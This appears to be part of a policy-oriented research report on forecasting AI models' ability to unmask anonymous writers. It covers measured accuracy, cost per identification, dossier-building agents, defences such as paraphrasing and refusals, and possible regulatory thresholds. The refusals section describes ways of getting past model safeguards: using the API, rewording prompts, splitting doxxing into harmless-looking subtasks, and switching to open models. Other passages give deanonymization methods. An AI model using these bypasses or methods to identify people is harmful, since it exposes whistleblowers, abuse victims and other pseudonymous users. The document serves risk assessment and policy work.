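Developers let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers. Desai and colleagues ran three models at different reasoning settings on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. They grouped the accounts by each model's familiarity rating.

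| Familiarity with the account | Fable 5.2, low effort | High | Maximum | Opus 5.5, low effort | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 18% | 38% | 11% | 15% | 34% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 71% | 85% | 61% | 65% | 76% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 90% | 89% | 76% | 78% | 88% |

Extra reasoning hardly changed Fable 5.2's results for accounts it had learned a lot about, since the model already named most of them. It helped most with accounts the model had learned only a little about. Desai and colleagues compare this to factual questions, where reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than well-known ones. The rise from 8% to 38% is based on only 19 accounts, so the rate at maximum effort could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Opus 5.5 had a similar increase and Gemini 4 Argon a smaller one, so the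 effect is unlikely to be chance.

Most of the improvement came between high and maximum effort. The main tests ran Fable 5.2 at high effort and most of the others at medium, so the published rates are probably lower than these models could achieve. A forecast should state the effort setting, because a searcher willing to spend more on compute can get some of the next model's accuracy from a current model.

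The two models ran at different settings, but the effort experiment suggests that extra reasoning was only a minor factor in Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5. Moving Opus 5.5 from medium to high effort changed its accuracy by less than two percentage points in every familiarity group, while the overall gap between the models on Reddit was 14 points. "High" may mean different amounts of reasoning in the two models, so the comparison isn't exact.

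Additional computation also helps the other methods. In pool matching, Lermen and colleagues got most of their recall at 99% precision from the reasoning stage. When Miralles-González and colleagues also compared each pair of texts with ten samples by other people, their largest model's average F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.75. For the smaller models, the benefit levelled off after a few samples.

### Why training data is hard to separate from ability

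A new model may do better simply because its developer trained it on more text by the people in the test. Fable 5.2's training data runs to June 2026, so it could include nearly everything the Reddit users posted in the year for which Desai and colleagues measured activity. Anthropic could have trained Opus 5.5 on fewer of those posts, or Opus 5.5 could have learned less from the same ones.

Outsiders can't tell whether a gain came from model size or training texts, because the developers of the leading closed models usually change both together and disclose neither. The two causes also interact. A large model may learn to recognise someone from 50 posts when a small one would need 500, so the same data can help a larger model more. Even a developer with full records couldn't always tell how much of a gain came from each cause.

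On Reddit, Fable 5.2's advantage over Opus 5.5 was larger for users who had posted more in the past year. In log-odds, it was 0.64 for users with 1 to 50 posts, 0.79 for those with 51 to 200, 1.04 for those with 201 to 500, and 1.37 for those with more than 500. Training on more recent Reddit posts could explain this, since the most active users would have added the most text, but so could better retention of the training data. The pattern did not hold for fiction. Among 39 stories by authors with fewer than 100 Goodreads ratings, Fable 5.2 identified the author of seven and Opus 5.5 of one, and the relative improvement was smaller for authors with more ratings.

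Testing the models on people who stopped writing in public before the older model's training data ends could help separate the causes. If the newer model is still much better at naming them, new posts can't be the reason, although its training data may include more of their old writing. The ICML reviews come close to this test because they date from 2020, but many of the reviewers have continued to publish.

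Researchers could run a stricter experiment with models whose training data is published, by training several sizes on the same texts and counting exactly how often each person appears in them. The models would need to succeed often enough to measure. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only downloadable model in the tests by Desai and colleagues, was right about 5% of the time on both the ICML reviews and Reddit. The three downloadable models that Wen and Li ran without web search did better on made-up interviews, so the experiment may already be possible with well-known people.

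Later models may get better at identifying people because they are more capable or because they have new training data. The difference matters most for people with a small public record. If ability is the main cause, later models may recognise them from what they have already written. If new training data is the main cause, those who stop posting will be at less risk than those who continue.

### Kelsey Piper's test in April 2026

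The common tests begin in September 2026, and most of what outsiders know about earlier models comes from individual reports. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has published a great deal online, wrote one for The Argument, titled *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She gave several models 125 words from an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released on 16 April, named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different well-known writer.

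Opus 4.7 also named Piper from a school progress report, a film review, a fantasy novel and a 15-year-old college application essay. It needed about 500 words of the novel. ChatGPT recognised the film review and the essay as hers. Piper had turned off the features that let a model see information about her, and she got the same answer for the column on a friend's computer and through Anthropic's API.

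Piper had given the film review to the previous version, Opus 4.6, a week earlier, and it had named someone else. This is a rare comparison of two successive models from the same line, but it involves one text and one author, so it can't show whether Opus 4.7 was better at identifying authors in general or only at identifying Piper.

One reader of The Argument suggested a different explanation. Piper is known for asking models to guess authors, so a model might name her whenever someone asks that question about an essay in roughly her style. Some evidence supports this. Her prompt for the film review described the passage as part of a series of tests, and when she tried a friend's messages from a private group chat, one of Opus 4.7's wrong guesses was Piper. Still, the tendency would have to be very strong to explain all five successes. If Opus 4.7 named her for one in five such texts regardless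 of who wrote them, it would get all five right only about once in 3,000 attempts. A better test would mix her texts with similar ones by other people and count how often the model wrongly named her.

Another reader tried to repeat the result and at first got other names, mostly those of writers listed in the reader's saved preferences. After deleting the preferences, the reader got Piper's name repeatedly. This replication shows that the answer didn't depend on Piper's account, but it tested the same author, so it doesn't show how many other people the model could name.

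Piper's results show that by April 2026 a public model could sometimes identify a prolific writer from a short unpublished text. They can't show how often this works, because writers the model fails to recognise have less reason to publish an article about it. Piper also tested some friends who publish little under their real names, and Opus 4.7 couldn't identify them.

She also made a testable forecast that within a year or two, a company would be able to paste a detailed anonymous review by a former employee into an AI model and learn who wrote it. By November 2026, this was still mostly untrue for people with little public writing. Fable 5.2 rarely recognised story writers without a Goodreads profile, even though they had published a story under their name.

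### Is there a plateau?

Desai and colleagues write that identifying authors with a simple prompt "shows no signs of plateauing", and nothing in their results suggests that accuracy has reached its limit. Fable 5.2 did better than every other model on all six sets of texts, and more reasoning raised its accuracy further. But six models released within about two months are too few to show a plateau even if one had begun. The only long series in the study concerns AI writing and ideas. Carbon's small gains over Argon also show that a newer model can be almost no better at naming people.

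The results for individual groups also suggest that progress will be uneven. Fable 5.2 has little room to improve at identifying the Reddit users it has learned most about, and it names almost nobody it doesn't recognise. Most of the room for improvement is among people models have learned a little about, and people they will learn more about as developers collect more of their writing.

Opus 5.5 gave the author a familiarity rating of at least 1.5 out of 3 for 397 of the 1,237 Reddit comments it answered. If a future model named the author correctly for all 397, and did no better than Opus 5.5 on the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 35%. Fable 5.2 has already reached 31%. To score well above 35%, a later model would have to name many authors whom Opus 5.5 rated below 1.5. Fable 5.2 may have begun to do so, in which case the limit for its successors is higher than 35%.

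Average accuracy could also fall while models improve, because more people are writing with AI. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 3.5% of the public journal reviews that a detector classed as AI-written, compared with 45% of those classed as human. A forecaster who uses new texts each year should report the results for human writing separately. Otherwise a change in how people write could be mistaken for a plateau in the models' ability.

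### A range for the next model

The two comparisons above give 11 gains, from −0.02 to 0.80, with a median of 0.26. If Fable 5.2's successor improves by an amount in that range, it will identify who wrote 55% to 74% of the ICML reviews and 31% to 50% of the Reddit comments, assuming the same prompt and level of effort. The median gain would give 62% and 37%. The 11 gains come from only two pairs of models, so the next change could fall outside their range, and the forecast ranges aren't 95% intervals.

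A better test is already possible with OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Sol came out on 17 November, seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol. Desai and colleagues used both models to detect AI writing, at almost the same cost per document for the same effort setting, but they didn't test GPT-6.2 Sol on naming people. If the same range of gains applies, it would identify who wrote 22% to 39% of the ICML reviews and 5% to 11% of the Reddit comments. A result outside those ranges would be a reason to widen the forecast for Fable 5.2's successor too.

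## From accuracy to people identified: costs, refusals and defences

Even a correct forecast that the next model will name the user behind 37% of Reddit comments leaves open how many people someone could identify with it. That also depends on how many targets the searcher tries, how many of them have a true match, and how much each attempt costs. For a searcher with a budget B who pays c per target,

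people identified = n · π · r, with n = min(M, B/c)

where n is the number of targets tried, M the number available, π the match prior and r the recall. Dividing the money spent by the people identified gives

cost per correct identification = c / (π · r)

Suppose a forum has 50,000 pseudonymous accounts and a company has $20,000 to spend on finding their owners. At $2 per account, it can try 10,000. If 40% of the owners have a public profile under their real name and the AI agent finds a quarter of those, the company identifies 1,000 people at $20 each. Doubling recall would double that number, and so would halving the price. But at 40 cents per account the company can afford to try all 50,000, so lowering the price further would not identify anyone else. Price therefore matters less in forecasts for a small forum, which depend mainly on accuracy, than in forecasts for a platform with millions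 of users.

### The cost of one correct identification

Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each profile their agent investigated. Dividing that by the success rate in each of their four groups gives the cost per correct identification:

| Targets | Tried | Correct | Cost per correct identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | $1.50–$6 |
| Reddit users in academic forums | 25 | 13 | $1.90–$7.70 |
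| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | $3.70–$14.70 |
| Reddit users in a career forum | 36 | 9 | $4–$16 |

The career forum figure comes from only nine successes, so allowing for sampling error, the true cost could be from about $2.40 to $29. The figure for the scientists is also uncertain because the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

These prices cover running the agent but not the work of building it and checking its answers, which could easily cost more than the search. The agent gave 251 names for the Hacker News users, 25 of them wrong. Having a person check every name at $20 each would add about $22 per correct identification. An employer looking for the author of one hostile post would probably pay for the check, but a scammer who contacts thousands of people might not.

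Naming authors from memory is cheaper still. Claude Fable 5.2 cost about 20 cents per document when Desai and colleagues used it to detect AI writing. If naming an author costs about the same, then at the model's 31% success rate on Reddit comments, each correct answer, which is only a username, would cost about 63 cents.

### Why careful users cost more

The Hacker News users had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and many wrote about their jobs. Attempts to identify people who leave such details out of their posts cost at least as much but succeed less often. If the agent could identify one careful user in 100, each success would cost $100 to $400.

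Even that figure assumes a searcher who doesn't care which users they find. Someone looking for one particular person can't move on to an easier target after a failure, and trying again may not help if the person has left nothing to find. In Wen and Li's experiments with made-up interviews, longer searches made little difference. No realistic budget would therefore be enough to identify some careful users.

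Careful users also make the results less reliable. Lermen and colleagues expect recall to be lower for ordinary users than in their tests, but they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same, because a well-calibrated system wouldn't make more wrong guesses. On Hacker News, the agent named the wrong person for 7.4% of targets. If that rate held while the agent correctly identified only 5% of ordinary users, a search of 10,000 accounts would produce 500 right names and 740 wrong ones, and precision would fall from 90% to 40%. The searcher couldn't easily correct this, because the agent has no adjustable confidence threshold. A forecast of how many people AI can identify should therefore also estimate how many it would wrongly name.

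### The cost of investigating a known person

Paleka and colleagues' agent starts with a person's name and enough information to tell them apart from others who share it, then writes a dossier using sources that anyone can query online. Their prices therefore don't apply to unmasking an anonymous account.

The agent compiled dossiers on about 140 consenting volunteers, according to Antipov's *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (2026), an article for a Russian security news site. An average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The agent used social networks, public registers and commercial databases, including services that search leaked data. Paleka and colleagues report that it also guessed the addresses of unlisted parts of websites and worked out time zones from timestamps on people's code. It deduced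 one volunteer's home address from a family email domain that encoded the street and house number.

Eighty-nine volunteers read their whole dossier and completed a questionnaire. On average, they rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10, and 27% rated the potential harm from its release as high. About 80% found at least one fact that they thought would be extremely hard to discover. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce something comparable, and 12% doubted that a professional could do it at all. About 50 volunteers did not complete the questionnaire, and the ratings could be too high if those people had duller or less accurate dossiers.

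The comparison with professionals is better evidence of cost because it doesn't depend on volunteers' guesses. Paleka and colleagues hired three private investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, to answer 88 questions about the families, relationships and homes of seven volunteers. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. Antipov gives these results:

| | Questions answered correctly | Average cost per investigation |
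|---|---|---|
| Investigators, about four hours | 55% | $284 |
| Agent, smaller budget | 55% | $16 |
| Agent, larger budget | 78% | $70 |

The eighteenfold saving is the ratio of $284 to $16. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators could answer. But its costs rose quickly as the questions got harder. With an average of about 12.6 questions per volunteer, the first 55% cost about $2.30 per correct answer, and the additional answers from the larger budget cost about $19 each. The investigators' answers cost about $41 each.

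The sample was only seven people, and the conditions favoured the agent because the investigators couldn't interview witnesses, visit places or use some offline sources. The saving therefore applies only to online research. If a full dossier takes 30 hours, an estimate based on the volunteers' guesses, the same work would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rate, or 22 times the agent's price.

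Nearly all the volunteers (97%) found at least one error. In a detailed check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% could not be settled. These results are consistent, because at a 3% error rate a dossier with 100 independent claims has a 95% chance of containing at least one false claim. In one case, the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of a volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements. According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements that participants assessed could have caused serious harm.

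Cheap dossiers still matter for forecasting deanonymization, because a searcher with a short list of suspects can start from their names and look for their anonymous accounts. A company that suspects one of its 200 employees of writing an anonymous post could buy a dossier on each of them for about $20,000 in total. The agent connected some volunteers to their anonymous profiles, but whether such a search would be worth the money depends on how often a dossier uncovers a hidden account.

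The researchers also tested decoys on one volunteer. They added a fictional girlfriend to the acknowledgements of a paper, changed the volunteer's birth year and home town on social media, and slightly changed internship dates on LinkedIn. 爱范儿 reports that the agent noted mild, deliberate obfuscation in its dossier. Only the fictional girlfriend had any effect, and investigating her added 5% to the cost. A test on one volunteer can't show whether decoys work in general, but forecasters have no reason to assume that they do.

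### Paraphrasing

People who want to stay anonymous can ask an AI model to rewrite their posts in a different style. The main benefit is lower recall, which means a searcher identifies fewer people. Each attempt still costs the same, so the cost per identification rises, but searches are so cheap that this is a weak deterrent. Even a defence that prevented two thirds of the successes on Hacker News would raise the cost per identification only from $1.50–$6 to $4.50–$18.

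In the paraphrasing test by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text twice, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon tried to name the original writers from the new versions.

| Texts | Model naming the author | Original | Paraphrased | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own private reviews | Both | about 41% | about 15% | 63% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% | 38% |
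| Public reviews | Both | 21–24% | about 15% | about a third |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% | 31% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% | 15% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% | 10% |

The benefit of paraphrasing varies so much that a forecast should use the figure for the relevant kind of text, not an average. Paraphrasing also did little to protect the best-known writers. Among 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 rated very familiar, it named 32 authors from the original stories and an average of 27.5 from the paraphrased versions.

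A better model can cancel out the protection that paraphrasing gives. Desai and colleagues didn't test Fable 5.2 on the paraphrased texts, but if paraphrasing cut its success rate on Reddit by the same proportion as Opus 5.5's, it would still identify the user behind about 19% of the paraphrased comments, more than the 17% Opus 5.5 managed on the originals. On this estimate, a Reddit user who started paraphrasing when Fable 5.2 came out would be slightly easier to identify than before its release.

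Few people are likely to paraphrase everything they post, and the total falls only in proportion to the number who do. If a share a of targets paraphrase and the rewriting prevents a share e of successes, the forecaster multiplies recall by

1 − a · e

If 10% of Reddit users paraphrased their posts and paraphrasing prevented 38% of successful identifications, the number of people identified would fall by less than 4%. A forecast for one person who paraphrases every new post can use the full 38%, provided that the searcher has no older posts in that person's own style. Paraphrasing may also protect less against pool matching and agent search than against naming from memory, because those two methods rely heavily on facts such as employers and home towns, which a faithful paraphrase keeps.

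### AI-written text as cover

Text that an AI writes from the start seems to hide its user much better than text it only paraphrases. A detector classed 770 of the 1,559 public journal reviews as AI-written, and the models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of these, compared with about 15% of paraphrased reviews. One likely reason is that a paraphrase keeps the reviewer's own arguments and references, while an AI asked to write a whole review may supply those too.

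The comparison exaggerates the benefit if reviewers who rely on AI were already harder to recognise, for instance because they have published less. A fairer test would have the same people write some reviews themselves and leave others to an AI. People who let an AI write for them also give up some of their own voice and perhaps their own opinions. And a post about a user's job in a small town can still identify them, even if an AI wrote it.

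Forecasters can account for this by measuring recall separately for human and AI-written texts, then weighting each by its share of the targets. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 21% of all reviews but only 3.5% of the AI-written ones, which implies about 39% for the human-written ones. If the AI-written share rose from a half to three quarters, the overall rate would fall to about 12%. The number of people identified would drop by more than 40%, but people who still wrote their own reviews would be just as likely to be identified as before.

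### Refusals

AI companies could train their models to refuse to identify people, but the models tested by Desai and colleagues seldom refused. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but for fewer than 2% of documents, counting written refusals and responses the provider blocked. The two models also sometimes answered that the author was "anonymous", usually because they found too little evidence. Altogether, Fable 5.2 gave no name for 6.9% of documents and Opus 5.5 for 6.0%. Fable 5.2 mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person in only 50 of its 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers.

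Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments (26%) through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 (1%) through the API, which lets other programs use the model directly. At present, a searcher can therefore avoid most refusals by using the API. Anthropic could evidently make refusals much more common than they are through the API. If the 26% rate applied everywhere and the refusals were random, accuracy on Reddit would fall from 31% to about 23%.

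Searchers can also get around refusals by changing the request. Lin, Pi and colleagues, in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, report that mainstream assistants often refuse requests that resemble doxxing (publishing someone's private details). When agents in the experiments by Lermen and colleagues refused to help, small changes to the prompt got around the refusal every time, according to iTnews' *AI can unmask online users for just a few dollars each*. In the earlier study of the interviewed scientists, Li got past safeguards by splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless. Pool matching splits the work this way by design, since summarising a profile and comparing two summaries are both routine tasks for a language model.

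If companies did make refusals hard to avoid, searchers could switch to models whose weights anyone can download. Romance scammers may do the same. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tested AI agents as scammers in a simulated online environment. Safeguards stopped the leading models, and very small models weren't capable enough. Medium-sized open models were capable enough, and their safeguards didn't stop them. They cut the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labour.

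For deanonymization, the loss from switching could be large at first. A forecaster can estimate the recall available to a searcher as the higher of two numbers:

r = max(r_open, (1 − f) · r_closed)

Here f is the share of requests that the closed model still refuses after the searcher has tried to get around its safeguards. On the private ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was right 55.4% of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open model in that test, was right 5.4% of the time. Fable 5.2 would have to refuse more than 90% of requests before DeepSeek became the better choice. If the closed models refused every request and DeepSeek were the best alternative, recall would fall about tenfold. DeepSeek probably isn't the best alternative, because three other open models named 15% to 28% of the people in Wen and Li's interviews without searching the web.

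Effective refusals would delay the trend until open models caught up. The forecaster could then use the accuracy of open models on each future date and treat their lag behind closed models as the length of the delay. Many people might welcome stricter refusals. In the study by Paleka and colleagues, 42% of volunteers thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help.

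### Limits on bulk data

Forums and social networks can slow down downloads, block automated collection and restrict bulk exports. These measures mainly affect pool matching, for which the total cost is

F + c · n

where F is the cost of building the database of candidates. If F is $10,000, it adds one dollar per target for someone who tries 10,000 accounts, but the full $10,000 for someone looking for one person. Making data more expensive to collect therefore deters small searches more than mass surveillance. The person with a single target also has an alternative, since an agent can search the open web without a database.

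Rate limits may only delay a determined searcher. At 1,000 profiles a day, one computer would take about three months to collect the 89,000 Hacker News accounts, and ten computers with separate limits would take about nine days.

A limit on the total amount of data could do more, because it makes the target's match less likely to be in the database. Suppose a searcher could collect only a random tenth of the Hacker News accounts. Each match would be easier to find in the smaller pool, with recall rising from 55% for 89,000 candidates to about 63% for 8,900, according to the fitted line. But only one target in ten would have a match in the pool, so the searcher would identify about 63 people per 1,000 targets instead of 552. The real number would probably be lower still, because the other 900 targets could produce false matches and force the searcher to require more confidence. A forecast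 should represent this kind of limit as a lower match prior and a smaller pool rather than lower recall.

That calculation assumes the searcher has no other source. Other sources often exist, such as downloadable archives of Reddit comments or the profiles that data brokers compile.

### Anonymizing text before release

Organisations that publish interviews, medical notes or court records can remove identifying details first. Counting the details removed can overstate how well this works. Someone's sex carries one bit of information and a full date of birth carries about 15, so a tool that deletes only the sex from a record containing both removes half of the details but only about a sixteenth of the information.

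*RAT-Bench* (2026) directly measures the risk that remains after anonymization. It tests 12 anonymization tools on text containing personal details, such as birth date and race, drawn from a 1% sample of US census records. Some tools look for names and places, some alter the wording, and others use a language model. An AI attacker then tries to recover the details from the anonymized text. If it infers even one direct identifier, the person counts as re-identified. For indirect identifiers, the benchmark uses the census data to estimate the risk of re-identification. Tools that look for names and places often performed poorly in Spanish and Chinese, while those based on language models worked well in both. A forecast for one language may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same tool.

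Anonymization lowers accuracy, but some results already include its effect. The 67% success rate on Hacker News was measured after a language model had removed names, handles and personal links, so a forecaster should not lower it again for removing the same details. Deleting employers, schools and places as well could reduce recall further. The best way to measure any reduction is to run the same system on the text before and after this deletion.

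The protection may also weaken as models improve, so a low risk score applies only to the attacker tested. Anyone who relies on such a score to publish sensitive interviews should repeat the test with new models and withhold the texts that would do the most harm if the protection later failed.

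## Choosing thresholds for dangerous capability

A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which a developer or public authority has to act. Under a simple threshold for deanonymization, a developer might have to add safeguards before releasing a new model that can name the writers of more than a quarter of the texts in a fixed test. Safeguards take time to build, so the developer also needs a forecast of when a model will cross the threshold.

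AI companies already use thresholds for other dangers. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well as before release. The company acted because it could not show that Astra was below the level, which is a stricter rule than waiting for proof that a model is above it.

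A developer's commitment to act when a model reaches a threshold matters as much as where the threshold is set, and it can range from pausing to publishing a report. In early versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next threshold, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't commit to following alone.

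### Privacy in the current frameworks

None of the three leading American developers has set a threshold for deanonymization. Their policies are the OpenAI framework above, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with EU and Californian law. The EU's guidance for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) is the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025).

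| Document | Date | Dangers it singles out | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | No category |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | 10 July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control | An example to consider |
| Google, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | The same weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | No category |
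| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | The same four as the EU code | No category |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | No category |

The companies leave privacy out because they reserve these policies for extreme harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and the company deals with other concerns through its usage policy and research on social impacts.

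A new category would fit more easily into Google's framework. In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches one of the framework's critical levels. So far Google has defined them only for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but it says it may add others and is still looking for new risk areas.

The EU code gives privacy a weaker status than the four dangers in the table, which companies that sign the code must always assess. These companies must also list other possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include "privacy and the protection of personal data". A company can consider privacy and still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to comply with the code, covers only the four compulsory risks.

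Civil society groups objected to this arrangement while the code was still a draft. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), points out that the EU's AI Act names harm to privacy as a risk, yet the draft put it on an optional list. A joint letter published by CDT (2025) complained that the draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis". The final wording is slightly stronger. The draft offered its extra risks "for potential consideration", while under the final code signatories "will draw upon" the examples.

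The code also requires a developer to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, if that involvement led to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. This could cover a mass deanonymization, but the report would come after people had lost their anonymity.

Companies can drop a risk category after adopting it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI included manipulation again in the policy it wrote for regulators a year later, but it calls its approach exploratory and has set no levels for it. Getting deanonymization onto a regulator's compulsory list would probably have more effect than persuading one company to add it voluntarily, but it wouldn't guarantee a usable threshold.

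### Legal and statistical tests of identifiability

For decades, privacy regulators have had to decide how easily someone must be identifiable before the law protects their data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. Under Recital 26, whether data is anonymous depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify a person, by either the organisation that holds the data or someone else. The cost, the time required and the available technology all count.

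This test has no numerical threshold, but it adjusts automatically as technology improves. A set of interviews could be anonymous when an organisation publishes it and become personal data years later because AI has improved.

The EU Court of Justice applied the test in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and given some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data isn't automatically personal data for every recipient. It depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people. But the SRB's duty to tell the commenters who might receive their data depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them, which it could. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed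 adding a version of this approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

The ruling makes AI's ability to name authors legally important, since the comments were free text. If a recipient could paste a comment into a model and get the author's name, removing the name from the file would no longer make the comment anonymous for that recipient. Few bank shareholders have written enough in public for a current model to recognise them, so the argument would be much stronger for peer reviews by well-known scientists.

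The UK's Information Commissioner's Office uses a "motivated intruder" test, in which an organisation imagines someone who wants to identify a person in the data but starts with no special knowledge. This intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may ask people questions, but has no specialist skills such as hacking and doesn't commit crimes. AI makes the intruder far more capable, because anyone can write a prompt. A realistic version of the test would give the intruder a leading model and a budget of a few dollars for each person they try to identify.

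The European Medicines Agency recommends that the clinical reports it publishes from drug companies carry a risk of re-identifying a patient no higher than 0.09. That is about one in 11, the chance of picking the right person from a group of 11 people who share the same details. Companies usually calculate this risk from facts such as age, sex and country, but we can also compare the limit with the success rates of language models.

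Desai and colleagues tested two Anthropic models on Reddit comments. For people with 1 to 50 posts in the forum that year, Claude Opus 5.5 named the user behind 7% of comments, which is below the agency's limit, and Claude Fable 5.2 named the user behind 13%, which is above it. The limit would therefore have allowed the release of these comments in September 2026 but not in November. Both models exceeded the limit for more active users. For people with no posts in the forum, the rate was 2% or less with both models.

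### The case for and against a formal threshold

Those who see anonymity as a public good have a strong reason to want a threshold. Rocher and colleagues call it "an essential property of democratic life" because it supports freedom of expression. Dissidents, abuse victims and whistleblowers may speak only if they expect to stay anonymous. If a government can cheaply identify everyone in a forum, many people may stop posting even if the government never tries to identify them.

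Deanonymization is also hard to undo. A company can correct a false statement or replace a stolen password, but a person whose name is attached to an old confession can't become anonymous again. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists irreversibility among the features that contribute to a systemic risk, along with asymmetric impact, where a few people can cause disproportionate harm. Asymmetric impact also applies here, because one person with a few thousand dollars could search for the owners of a thousand accounts.

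The case against setting a threshold for deanonymization starts from the companies' own definitions. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria: it has a plausible route to severe harm, tests can measure it, and the harm is severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Deanonymization is measurable and often impossible to remedy. It also has a good claim to be new, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if people couldn't have achieved it at the same scale or cost with 2021 tools.

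The capability probably doesn't meet the severity criterion. Even $100 billion in damage would require 100 million people to lose $1,000 each. A repressive government could kill or imprison thousands of people after identifying them, but it would also need police and prisons, and it might have found many of them without AI. OpenAI's framework for regulators has a lower threshold, which includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An armed group that used AI to identify informants could kill that many people. The 2026 studies measured accuracy and cost, so they don't show how likely this is.

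Another objection is that the methods are already public, so restricting one company's model would achieve little. Google's framework allows for this kind of argument. Google considers the extra risk from releasing its own model low if other models are about as capable and have few protections. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the EU AI Office and companies that signed the code discussed such clauses in July 2026.

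For deanonymization, this objection is only partly right. Lermen and colleagues described their agent in general terms but withheld the agent and its exact prompts to prevent misuse. A model can name an author from memory with only a simple prompt, so withholding the method would do little to prevent that. But Fable 5.2 was about ten times as accurate on the private conference reviews as the only downloadable model tested, so restricting it would matter until other models caught up.

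Opponents can also argue that privacy law is the right tool because it applies to the people who search and the organisations that hold the data. Privacy law works fairly well against a large company that wants to match forum posts to its customers, since the company has a reputation and assets to lose, but it works badly against a stalker or a foreign intelligence service. Regulators are also unlikely to notice a search that costs $2 and leaves no trace on the target's account. A model's developer can see and refuse the request, at least when the model runs on the developer's servers.

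On current evidence, the opponents are right that deanonymization doesn't belong in the same category as biological weapons. That is a reason to give deanonymization a lower threshold with lighter duties, such as one of Google's tracked levels. If a model crossed that threshold, its developer might have to publish success rates for different groups of people and make the model refuse the same requests in every product. The second duty would have an immediate effect, because Fable 5.2 declined far more Reddit requests through Claude Code than through the API.

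### Five possible triggers

Setting a threshold also requires choosing what to measure. The table compares five measures, most of them taken from studies and laws. Those sources don't set a level at which an AI developer must act, so the levels in the table are only illustrations.

| Trigger | Illustrative level | Source of the measure | Have AI systems reached it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at fixed precision and pool size | 50% recall at 90% precision among 1 million candidates | Lermen and colleagues | Uncertain, with forecasts of 45% to 50% |
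| Gain over a skilled investigator | Equal success at a tenth of the cost | Similar comparisons in company frameworks, for other dangers | Measured on a related task only |
| Cost per correct identification | $10 | The GDPR, which lists cost as a factor | Yes, for people who are easy to find |
| Success against exposed groups | 5% of volunteers posing as whistleblowers | No published trigger | Not measured |
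| Naming from a single text | 25% of private texts in a fixed test | Desai and colleagues | Yes, for published researchers |

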